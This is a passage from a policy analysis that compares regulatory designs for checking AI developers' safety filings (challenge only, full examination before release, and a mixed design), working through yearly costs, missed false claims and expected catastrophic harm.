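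Still, parts of the arrangement would transfer easily. A second team can rerun a jailbreak test or inspect the same logs. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. If the official ordered these assessments at random, instead of only after something had gone wrong, verifiers would know that any report might be rechecked. The official could also assign the original verifier, whom the developer chooses under the current bill.

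### Thirty filings a year

A worked example shows how the designs compare. As before, developers submit 30 filings a year with 20 claims each, and one claim in ten is false. Suppose two claims in each filing are grave. That makes 60 grave claims, six of them false, and 540 ordinary claims, 54 of them false. The other assumptions are:

- Examining a whole filing costs $5 million, made up of $1 million for each grave claim and $3 million for the 18 others.
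- Examiners and auditors catch half of the false claims they check.
- Challengers defeat 20% of the false claims that remain. Each challenge costs $2 million, and half of them succeed.
- In the mixed design, examiners check all the grave claims before release, and auditors check one ordinary claim in five afterwards.

| | Challenge only | Full examination | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $48 million | $174 million | $119 million |
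| False claims caught before release | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| False claims caught later | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| False claims missed | 48 | 24 | 41 |
| Grave false claims missed | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The cost of full examination includes $24 million for challenges, which outsiders can still bring. The mixed design catches far fewer false claims than full examination but just as many grave ones, and it costs $55 million less. It would need many skilled people. If each grave claim took four person-months to examine, as the outside review of DeepMind's safety case did, 60 of them would occupy 20 experts for a year.

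The ranking depends on how much harm false claims do. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model stays in use for two years, a correction takes one year, and a grave false claim adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. An ordinary false claim does $50,000 of harm a month, which is the earlier $1 million divided among 20 claims. When the harm from both kinds of claim is included, challenge alone costs society about $10.9 billion, while full examination and the mixed design each cost about $5.6 billion.

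Challenge alone is the cheapest design if the extra risk from a grave false claim is below about one in 79,000 a year, or if examination delays every release by more than about three and a half months, again assuming that a month's delay costs users $50 million per model. This delay threshold is longer than in the earlier example because each filing now contains two claims that could conceal a catastrophe.

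The result also changes if examiners are poor at finding grave false claims. If they caught only 1% of them, as might happen when someone had left filters switched off, the mixed design would prevent $108 million of catastrophic harm and cost about $71 million more than challenge alone. Delaying all 30 models by a single day would cost another $50 million, making challenge alone cheaper overall.

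The mixed design and full examination are much closer in cost, with the mixed design only $28 million cheaper. Full examination becomes the cheaper option if an ordinary false claim does more than about $103,000 of harm a month, roughly twice the assumed figure. But if also checking the ordinary claims would delay each release by even one more day, the mixed design is much cheaper.

Sorting the claims correctly matters more. If the regulator mistakes one false grave claim for an ordinary one, examiners won't check it before release, and expected harm rises by about $820 million. A regulator that is unsure whether a claim is grave should therefore examine it, unless that would delay the release by several weeks.

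The calculation assumes that challengers still contest claims after examiners have approved them. If approval deters all challengers, full examination misses 30 false claims instead of 24, which is still fewer than the 48 missed by challenge alone. But if examiners also caught only 10% of false claims, they would miss 54, and the public would be better off with challenge alone. In general, examination that deters every challenger lets more false claims through than challenge alone whenever examiners catch a smaller share than challengers would have.

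The regulator could instead use the money it saves on ordinary claims to have a second team examine the grave ones separately. If each team catches half of the false claims, and their misses are independent, together they catch three-quarters. The number of grave false claims missed falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and the total cost rises to $178 million, about the same as examining every claim once.
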